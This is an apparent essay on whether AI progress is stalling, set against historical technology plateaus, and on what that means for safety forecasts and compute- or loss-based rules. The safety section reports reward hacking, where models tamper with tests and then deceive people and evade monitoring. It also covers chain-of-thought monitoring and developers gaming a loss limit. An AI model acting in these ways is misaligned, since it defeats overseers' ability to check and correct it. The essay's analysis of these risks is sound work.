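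One of the essay's examples shows why new techniques are easy to dismiss. The essay mocked a new OpenAI system for inventing expert opinion on the benefits of eating a sock. That system was InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI used the same technique for ChatGPT, which it released eight months after the essay. A forecaster looking for a possible successor to plain scaling could therefore have found one in a system the essay cited as a failure.

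Marcus has not withdrawn the argument. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he writes that he would raise the same concerns again. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he describes the essay as being about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. Gains from reinforcement learning are compatible with that claim, because it is about what scaling alone can achieve. Later progress counts heavily against the much broader claim that deep learning was near a wall.

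### The trillion-dollar programming model

In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2023) estimated what more spending on training would achieve. Lohn converted OpenAI's scaling curve for problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train.

| Training cost | Projected share of programs that work |
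|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | 91% |

When the report came out, a system that used GPT-4 more inventively already held the HumanEval record, at 94.4%. Lohn estimated that reaching this score by scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

Small models soon scored above the trillion-dollar projection. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) reports 92.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters and 88.4% for one with 7 billion. If Alibaba trained the larger model on about 23 trillion tokens in total, its compute would have cost roughly $10 million to $30 million at the prices Lohn used. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports about 96% for GPT-5. In the same tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored from 68% to 96%, depending on the style of reasoning included with the problem.

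The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's curve covered only 23 problems of one difficulty level, whereas the later scores are for the full set. HumanEval had also been public since 2021, so some newer models may have seen its answers. The quadrillion-dollar figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. A simple power law for the negative logarithm of the pass rate, drawn through the first two rows of the table, reaches 94.4% at a few trillion dollars, which is still an absurd price for a gain that better methods had already delivered.

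Lohn's projection was about one technique, with everything else held fixed. Lohn didn't claim that AI programming was near its limit, and concluded that ingenuity can beat spending. When it was published, the projection was already out of date as a forecast of how well AI would write programs.

The report also found that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly. A line with a kink fitted the data far better than a straight one, with a BIC advantage of 32, where 5 to 10 already counts as strong. Lohn saw this as an early sign that diminishing returns were discouraging developers. But the data covered only inputs, and chip supply or the time needed to build data centres could also have slowed their growth.

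### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. For decades it rose because of a method that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM developed in the early 1970s. Borkar and Chien (2011) explain the arithmetic in *The Future of Microprocessors*. About every two years, engineers made transistors 30% smaller in each dimension, which doubled the number that fitted on a chip and let each switch about 1.4 times as fast. They also lowered the voltage by 30%. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third, of its previous value.

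| Per generation | Voltage falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | 2 times | 2 times |
| Clock speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 times | 0.7 times |
| Power used by the chip | about the same | 2 times |

The voltage couldn't keep falling because lowering a transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on, makes it leak exponentially more current while it is off. Without further voltage reductions, power doubles each generation, and a desktop chip soon becomes too hot to cool at a reasonable cost.

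Sources differ slightly on when growth in single-core performance slowed. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), programs running on a single core sped up by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), Hennessy and Patterson put the end of rapid growth at about 2002. They find that Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost vanished by 2012.

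Processor clock speeds stalled before the scaling behind them had fully ended. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz and colleagues (2012) offer an explanation based on a database of 790 processors. Clock speed depends on how fast transistors switch and how much work the designer fits into each clock cycle. Designers had been reducing that work by dividing instructions into ever smaller steps, from two stages in Intel's 386 of 1985 to more than thirty in a late Pentium 4. Faster transistors alone would have raised clock speeds to only about 500 megahertz by 2012.

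The extra speed generated more heat, and power per unit of chip area rose about 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. Designers then went back to fewer, longer steps to save energy, while transistors continued to get faster. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the flat clock speed hid the continuing improvement in transistors.

### Dividing a processor's gains into parts

Hennessy and Patterson use a formula that separates the sources of speed:

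Time per program = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

Faster clocks shorten the last term, and better architecture mostly reduces the number of cycles per instruction. Adding cores, which are complete processors on the same chip, multiplies total throughput if there is enough work to share out. For an imaginary chip, the parts might develop like this:

| Year | Clock (gigahertz) | Instructions per cycle | Cores | Billions of instructions a second |
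|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 24 |

Throughput rises eightfold in each decade, although the clock supplies a factor of six in the first and nothing in the second.

Switching to several cores helps because of Pollack's rule, an empirical finding that a core's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count. Borkar and Chien considered how a designer in 2018 might use 150 million transistors for logic, compared with 25 million in a typical core of 2008.

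| Design | Speed of each core | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One core of 150 million transistors | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Six cores of 25 million | 1.0 | 6 |
| Thirty cores of 5 million | 0.45 | 13 |

These figures leave out any gain from faster clocks. The third design has more than five times the throughput of the first, but a program that can use only one core would run less than a fifth as fast on it as on the first. Hennessy and Patterson point to Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a program that can't be split up limits the gain from adding cores. If that part takes 1% of the original running time, 64 cores make the program less than 40 times as fast. So whether the industry had slowed down after 2005 depended on which programs a user ran.

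It is uncertain how much of the historical gain in processor performance came from manufacturing and how much from architecture. Borkar and Chien attribute almost a hundredfold of a 1,000-fold gain over twenty years to faster transistors, which leaves little more than a factor of ten for architecture. Danowitz and colleagues find that manufacturing and architecture contributed nearly equally. After adjusting for manufacturing, they measure a hundredfold improvement since the 386, but this includes better software. The two teams also used different processors and methods. Both could still see that clock speeds had stopped rising, because manufacturers publish them.

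Benchmark results alone would have been more confusing. Scores on one program in the standard SPEC tests rose 18-fold on the same hardware because better compilers (the software that translates programs for the processor) optimised its main loop. Many "single-core" results also came from tests with a setting that lets the software use several cores. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024, and the fitted line still rises by about 1.1 points a year, long after clock speeds levelled off.

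### Studies of many technologies

Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) examined the disk drive industry. Individual components seemed to follow S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some manufacturers got far more performance from an established component than competitors who had judged it mature. Those who switched early to the new component gained no clear advantage. Christensen also suspected that such judgements were partly self-fulfilling, since a company that expects a technology to stall moves its engineers to other work, and progress then stops.

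A flat curve at one company is therefore weak evidence about a technique, as with OpenAI's pretraining loss before 2026.

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in the markets for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found that technologies generally didn't follow a single S-curve. Performance instead rose in sudden, irregular jumps separated by long periods of no improvement. New technologies also didn't always fit the standard account, in which they start out worse than old ones and overtake them once.

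If a typical technology goes through four flat periods and only the last is permanent, a forecaster who declares the technology exhausted each time will be wrong three times out of four. But some of these flat periods may be gaps between products, when laboratories were still making progress. A similar study of returns to research effort might find smoother curves.

Older technologies sometimes improve because a rival appears. Henderson cites earlier research on household iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, which all got much better when electric or diesel competitors threatened them. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes work by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner, who looked at the surrounding products as well as the competing technologies. X-ray lithography shows why the surrounding products matter. It needed new masks, the templates that carry the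 circuit pattern. These were fragile and had to be as small as the finished circuit, while optical masks could be five times as large.

### Signals that separated the real stall from the false ones

The clearest difference is that clock speeds had stopped rising across the industry, even though transistors kept shrinking and manufacturers still had strong reasons to sell faster chips. Lithography experts forecast the end of a technology that was still improving. Minsky and Papert doubted networks that hardly anyone knew how to train. Marcus did have some disappointing results, but most came from models without the later training stages that soon helped.

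The physical arguments also differed in how many ways around the limit they covered. A chip's power depends on capacitance, voltage and clock speed, and engineers understood what constrained each of them. The lithography forecast was based on a careful analysis of wavelength but included little analysis of whether the lens and k₁ could change. Before accepting a limit, a forecaster can write down every factor in the formula and ask who is working to change it. This helps less with AI techniques, because their limits rarely come with a formula as complete as the one for a chip's power. Even the argument about clock speed depended on the use of silicon transistors and the need for affordable cooling, and it held partly because nobody found a cheap way around either constraint.

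Rising heat or prices did not reliably show that a technology was exhausted. Heat was a real warning for processors, but optical lithography still had decades left after the price of an aligner had risen from a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s to two or three million by the early 1990s. Heavy investment in a replacement was also an unreliable sign. Companies put large sums into both X-ray lithography and multicore processors, but only the investment in multicore processors followed a real limit.

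### Whether the famous cases mislead

People mostly remember the times experts wrongly judged a technology to be exhausted, which can make such judgements seem less reliable than they are. As an invented example, suppose experts make 100 of these judgements and 60 are right. Writers retell half of the 40 wrong ones, because they are surprising, but only one in twenty of the right ones. Readers then hear of 20 failures and 3 successes, and conclude that experts are wrong 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Nobody seems to know the real numbers.

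Marcus lists expert systems, Bayesian networks and support vector machines as earlier favourites in AI. A sceptic who had predicted that any of these would stop driving progress would have been broadly right, but few people tell that story. Optimists have made memorable mistakes too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Six years later, Marcus pointed out that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

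Selection can also make wrong forecasts look right. If X-ray aligners had been ready on schedule, chip makers would have switched to them, and the record for optical lithography would have ended near the predicted 1.4 micrometres. Henderson notes that historians could then have presented optical lithography as a technology that ran into a physical limit. We know the forecast was wrong only because the replacement was late. Where a good replacement arrived on time, nobody found out how much further the old technique could have gone.

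A fairer test would collect every dated forecast from old roadmaps and trade journals before checking which came true. Even then, twenty forecasts about lithography would be much weaker evidence than twenty about different technologies, because the lithography experts shared the same assumptions. Sood and Tellis avoided some selection bias by following the competing technologies in each market, whether or not they had become famous. But their sample contains only technologies that reached the market, so it can't show how often an early stall is permanent.

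## What a plateau in one technique changes in safety timelines and rules

Safety researchers and lawmakers have to make plans before anyone knows whether a stall is permanent. Many of those plans depend on a forecast, such as when AI systems will be able to do most AI research without people. That forecast can shift by years depending on which techniques the forecaster expects to keep yielding gains.

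### How far a forecast date can move

Suppose a dangerous ability will appear in a model that scores 20 ECI points above today's best. At 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for reasoning models, that model would arrive 1.4 years after December 2026, in May 2028. At 6 points a year, the pace for models without long reasoning, it would arrive after 3.3 years, in April 2030.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, reinforcement learning for reasoning keeps working for six months and then stops contributing. By then the best score will have risen by 7 points, with 13 still to go. Those 13 points take 11 months if a new technique restores the old pace at once. They take 26 months if nothing replaces reinforcement learning, which is a delay of about 15 months.

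A successor that comes late still helps. Each year of waiting for one costs only about 7 months, because the other techniques continue to supply 6 of the 14 points. Let p be the chance that a successor is ready in time, and suppose that late ones turn up at random after an average wait of μ years. The expected delay in years is then

D = (1 − p) × (8/14) × μ(1 − e^(−T/μ))

T is the longest wait that matters, 13/6 or about 2.2 years. After that, the slower techniques have covered the 13 points by themselves.

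| Chance that a successor is ready in time | Expected delay if none comes later | Expected delay if a late one takes two years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 70% | 4.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 7.4 months | 4.5 months |
| 30% | 10.4 months | 6.4 months |

These averages look reassuringly small, but hardly any single outcome is close to them. If a successor has a 70% chance of arriving on time and no chance of arriving later, the delay is either zero or 15 months. A forecaster who publishes only a median date would report no change. Evidence of a plateau mostly pushes back the latest dates in the forecast and leaves the earliest plausible date, which matters most for safety planning, unchanged.

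The delay also depends on how fast the other techniques are improving. The 6 points a year figure comes from 2023 to early 2025, when the loss of OpenAI's ordinary base models was almost flat. If the other techniques now supplied 10 points a year, losing the gains from reasoning without a replacement would cause a delay of between four and five months instead of 15.

### Will another technique arrive in time?

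Forecasters who extrapolate the overall capability trend assume that other techniques will take over as each one plateaus. This assumption is fairly reasonable. When one technique disappoints, researchers move to others, and some of those may already exist but get little compute because the current one yields larger gains. An older technique can also take over again. At OpenAI, for example, pretraining started to improve quickly again in 2026, after two years in which reasoning had supplied most of the gains.

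Other people think it was luck each time a new technique took over from one that had plateaued. Reasoning models arrived while OpenAI's ordinary base models were hardly improving, and without reasoning models overall progress might well have slowed. The record is also very short. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for such cases, gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance of another success after n successes in a row. If RLHF and RLVR count as two successes in two attempts, that chance is 75%. The chance that the next three techniques all arrive in time is then 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6, or 50%.

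Even two successes is a generous count, because pretraining was still improving quickly when developers introduced RLHF. Speed-ups at individual companies don't add to the count either. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was the one OpenAI had already had in 2024, the two count as one success for the industry.

According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If so, past gaps between breakthroughs would overestimate the wait for the next one. But pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments that might lead to a replacement all need the same chips, so a shortage could slow them all at once.

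On this evidence, relying on the overall capability trend seems reasonable for a forecast of a year or two, which depends on at most one new technique. A forecast for 2035 probably depends on several, and the smooth trend so far is very weak evidence about whether they will arrive.

### Should a plateau lengthen forecasts as much as success shortened them?

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post written before GPT-5 came out, argues that many forecasters have been inconsistent. Scaling laws had been a main reason to expect powerful AI soon, and people moved their dates closer each time pretraining beat expectations. By 2025, some of the same people believed that pretraining was largely exhausted, yet they had hardly moved their dates back. According to the post, if pretraining's success is evidence for earlier dates, its failure must be equally strong evidence for later ones.

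If success would raise a forecast, the laws of probability require failure to lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. The expected change must be zero before the result is known. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI by 2030 a 40% chance and thinks the next big pretraining run has an 80% chance of success. If success would raise the forecast to 45%, failure has to lower it to 20%, because 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%. The surprising failure should move the forecast four times as far as the expected success, so the post's demand was, if anything, too mild for people who had been confident in scaling.

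One commenter questioned the evidence for failure, pointing out that the models people compared with GPT-4.5 had probably used more compute than the original GPT-4, so the comparison showed the effect of perhaps three times the compute. This commenter expected the largest training systems of 2028 to 2030 to offer 120 to 250 times the compute used for GPT-4.5, and was not convinced that the effect of the smaller increase could predict that of the larger one. Another commenter said that pretraining doesn't have to scale forever, only far enough to produce base models that reinforcement learning can turn into automated AI researchers. A third agreed with the post, because nobody had shown that later training scales as reliably as pretraining.

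For a few months the evidence seemed to favour longer forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Although the horizon doubled faster in 2025 than in 2024, in about 135 days rather than 185, much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps.

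The forecasts then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the shift came from Kokotajlo lowering the time horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

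In November 2026 the group moved its dates again, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

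Their date still depends heavily on the method. Fitting their full model to METR's estimate of the current speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives July or September, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. These methods all use totals and don't identify which technique is producing the progress or estimate how long that technique will last.

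So anyone who lengthened their forecast in mid-2025 moved it away from what later evidence supported. That doesn't refute the post's reasoning, which depended on the false premise that pretraining was exhausted. OpenAI's flat years are a better test of that reasoning, because its base models hardly improved but its ECI scores rose faster than before, much as the reply about good-enough base models would suggest. A modest lengthening was still defensible in 2025, when nobody outside the companies had the loss figures. The superhuman researcher hasn't arrived yet, so the forecasts for 2027 could also be wrong.

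### How a change of technique alters safety work

If the best score rises by 14 points in each of two years, those years can still call for quite different safety work, depending on which technique produced the gains. When reinforcement learning produces them, safety teams have to worry about mistakes in the reward, because the model learns to exploit them. For example, if a programming task counts as solved whenever its tests pass, a model may learn to tamper with the tests.

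Such habits can spread. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations their training had not covered. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with their own scoring rules, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If only 1% of several thousand environments are flawed, training still rewards the wrong behaviour in dozens of them. As reinforcement learning grows, safety teams therefore have to spend more of their time checking environments.

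Faster pretraining creates a different problem because abilities can appear that nobody trained for. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) relays Pachocki's account that, soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more field-changing abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them.

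A developer's preparation time depends on how fast the loss falls. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's recent models, the loss falls from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months, compared with about three to four years at the rate of the flat years. A safety team that had planned around the plateau would have lost most of its preparation time when the plateau ended.

Pretraining gives some warning because large runs last months and, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can start from an existing base model, which leaves less time. DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher. A developer who ran safety tests only on new base models would have missed that gain. Repeating the tests during later training would fix this, and it is practical because developers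 save versions of the model as they go.

Reasoning models also have a safety advantage, because a monitor can read their written reasoning. If stronger base models can solve the same problems in fewer written steps, monitors will have less to read, so a shift back towards pretraining wouldn't necessarily be safer.

Outsiders lose information in any such shift. They can roughly estimate the size of a large pretraining run from chip purchases and power use, but they can't estimate the quality of a reinforcement learning environment or the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning this way. Even inspectors with access may be able to share little of what they learn, because evidence that shows the public which technique is working would often also help competitors use it. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment protected information that could speed up other developers.

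### Rules that count training compute

Several governments wrote their first rules for advanced AI when pretraining was the main source of progress. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* criticised these rules for assuming that pretraining would remain so. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order set a similar threshold at 10^26, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. US export controls on advanced chips follow the same logic, since they aim to keep adversaries from carrying out very large training runs.

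Caputo sees why governments liked this approach. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so only a few companies can afford them, and regulators can track those companies through the resources they use. Scaling laws also roughly predict what the next model will be able to do, and small firms and ordinary users escape the regulatory burden. These advantages shrink if capability comes from better reasoning on a moderate base model, because more companies can then reach the frontier in ways that are harder to monitor.

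Besides the compute threshold, the European law lets the Commission classify a model because of its measured capabilities or by its own decision. But Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than a mere presumption should, because an office with limited staff needs a way to choose which models to examine. The law counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording can be read broadly enough to cover the real source of a reasoning model's abilities.

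Even if the European compute threshold were read generously, to include reinforcement learning, it would have helped little with the early reasoning models. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added about 18% to the compute behind V3. If a base model used 8 × 10^24 operations, an extra 18% would bring it to 9.4 × 10^24, still under the threshold of 10^25. Yet its score might have risen by as much as ordinary models gained in a year.

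Better methods also make a fixed compute threshold less effective, because equally capable models can be trained with less compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls tenfold in 27 months. Matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would then take only 10^25. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that in small models, better data alone cut the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, better data alone would cut the compute needed tenfold in about five and a half years.

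Caputo relied partly on reports from late 2024 that pretraining was reaching its limits, which the loss figures have since undercut. The criticism still holds because it depends only on other techniques and better methods mattering, and they clearly do. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, far below outside estimates. These included models that advanced the frontier. The threshold in the revoked American order would therefore have left out some of the most capable models in the world, and outsiders would have assumed that it covered them.

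### Pachocki's proposal to limit the loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026 to support a different kind of rule. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. According to KIberblick, his example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning.

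A limit on compute misses improvements in training text and methods, which let a developer reach a lower loss with the same chips. This is its main weakness, and a limit on loss avoids it. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss has also stayed useful longer than benchmarks, which models saturate within a few years.

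Pachocki himself named four weaknesses of limits based on loss. Companies measure loss on different text, so their figures aren't comparable. Loss doesn't correspond to any particular task, and it leaves out reasoning and everything else that happens after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go. Close to the floor, a tiny improvement in loss might mean a large jump in ability, so limits set at equal intervals of loss would become looser when they mattered most.

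The plateau shows how serious the third weakness could have been. If OpenAI had accepted a limit of 0.85 when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, its base models would have reached that limit only in February 2026, on the fitted line. OpenAI could have released o1, o3 and GPT-5 in the meantime without breaking its promise. Then, with the loss falling seven times as fast, the limit would have stopped the company almost at once.

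### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 with figures that make the same point, using Anthropic's AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, not the most.

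His second objection is that a developer could make the loss worse on purpose, with almost no effort and without weakening the model. His third is that developers who may not improve their base models will put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller base models. Kaplan thinks this is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. The limit, which is meant to buy time for safety research, could therefore make that research harder.

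The strength of the third objection depends on how much reinforcement learning can still improve a fixed base model. If it is close to a ceiling, developers pushed towards it will gain little, and the limit will slow them down much as Pachocki hopes. If it can still produce large gains, the limit will mainly change where the risk comes from. The case for a loss limit depends on which of these is true, and no company has published the curve that would settle it.

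Alongside the loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. A composite index makes sense for this purpose because the danger of an ability doesn't depend on how the model acquired it. However, the index hides which technique produced the gains, which is a serious drawback for forecasting.

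A developer could stay under a limit based on such an index by restricting the tokens and tools a model gets during testing, since the score depends on both. The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini is 5 points wide, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the recent pace, and companies would surely argue over which end counts.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that depends even less on any single technique. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and would slow frontier development more generally. Faisal describes a related idea, in which companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier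 model before using it for AI research. This delay would apply whether the model's gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a technique not yet invented. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes stopping development altogether.

### Gaming the limit and storing up progress

The AI Futures Project examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing down (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

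They illustrate gaming with a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. As a milder example, suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give one common symbol, which makes up 1% of the test text, a probability of only 1 in 22,000. The loss would be 10 instead of about 0.70 each time the symbol occurs, and the average would rise to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 10, or 0.79. The model would then appear well short of the range that worries Pachocki.

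An auditor who read the training code would notice something that crude. Larsen and two colleagues worry more about changes a company might make for honest reasons, such as training its models to predict several tokens at once, switching tokenizers, or adding data that happens to worsen the loss on the test text. Auditors could give a suspect model a little extra training to bring out hidden ability, but that may not always work, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as cheating. The three worry less about the difficulty of comparing companies, because a third party could build a shared test set.

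Their other main concern is an "overhang." While a limit holds, researchers keep finding better training methods that nobody is allowed to use fully. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ends. With the compute needed for a given result halving every eight months and training compute growing fourfold a year, developers could train with about 11 times as much effective compute when a one-year limit expired as when it began.

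If gw is right about OpenAI's catch-up in 2026, it was a naturally occurring example of an overhang. A deliberate limit could also end in a catch-up, and outsiders who saw the flat loss beforehand might again conclude that the technique was exhausted.

Larsen and colleagues don't regard the overhang as a decisive objection. Almost every way of slowing AI creates one, and the later surge cancels the delay only if it is large enough. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, so that less unused progress builds up. They are less sure about reinforcement learning. Today's base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even more capable systems despite the limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore have to cover more than pretraining.

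### The cost of each mistake

Declaring a plateau too early and missing a real one do different kinds of damage, and for a safety project that needs two years, the early declaration is clearly worse. Using the dates from the beginning of this section, the dangerous model arrives in 3.3 years if the plateau is real and in 1.4 years if it isn't. A team that wrongly believes in the plateau plans for 3.3 years, so its project is unfinished when the model arrives. A team that misses a real plateau rushes out a cruder version within 1.4 years, then has almost two years to improve it.

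Missing a plateau has drawbacks, though. Governments that hurry may write poor rules, and a pause in development delays useful products along with dangerous ones. Researchers who keep warning of a date that passes without incident will find it harder to get attention the next time. The rules may also target the wrong thing, as when a regulator counts the computing operations used in pretraining while the gains come from reinforcement learning.

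How sure one needs to be depends on the decision. Let q be the probability that a technique has saturated, a the cost of acting on that belief if it is false, and b the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting is better when

q > a / (a + b)

Inspecting reinforcement learning environments is useful even if pretraining hasn't stalled, so a, the loss from acting on a plateau that isn't real, is small. If b, the loss from failing to act on a real plateau, is nine times as large, a 10% chance of a plateau is enough to justify inspections. For repealing a reporting rule on large pretraining runs, a is the larger loss. Keeping the rule during a real plateau only adds some paperwork, but if the rule is repealed and pretraining recovers, the government no longer gets reports on those runs. If a is nine times as large as b, repeal makes sense only when the chance of a plateau is above 90%.

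Suppose a regulator had read the reports of late 2024 and thought the chance of a pretraining plateau was about even. That regulator should therefore have started monitoring reinforcement learning and kept the rule for pretraining, and both steps would have been useful by the spring of 2026.
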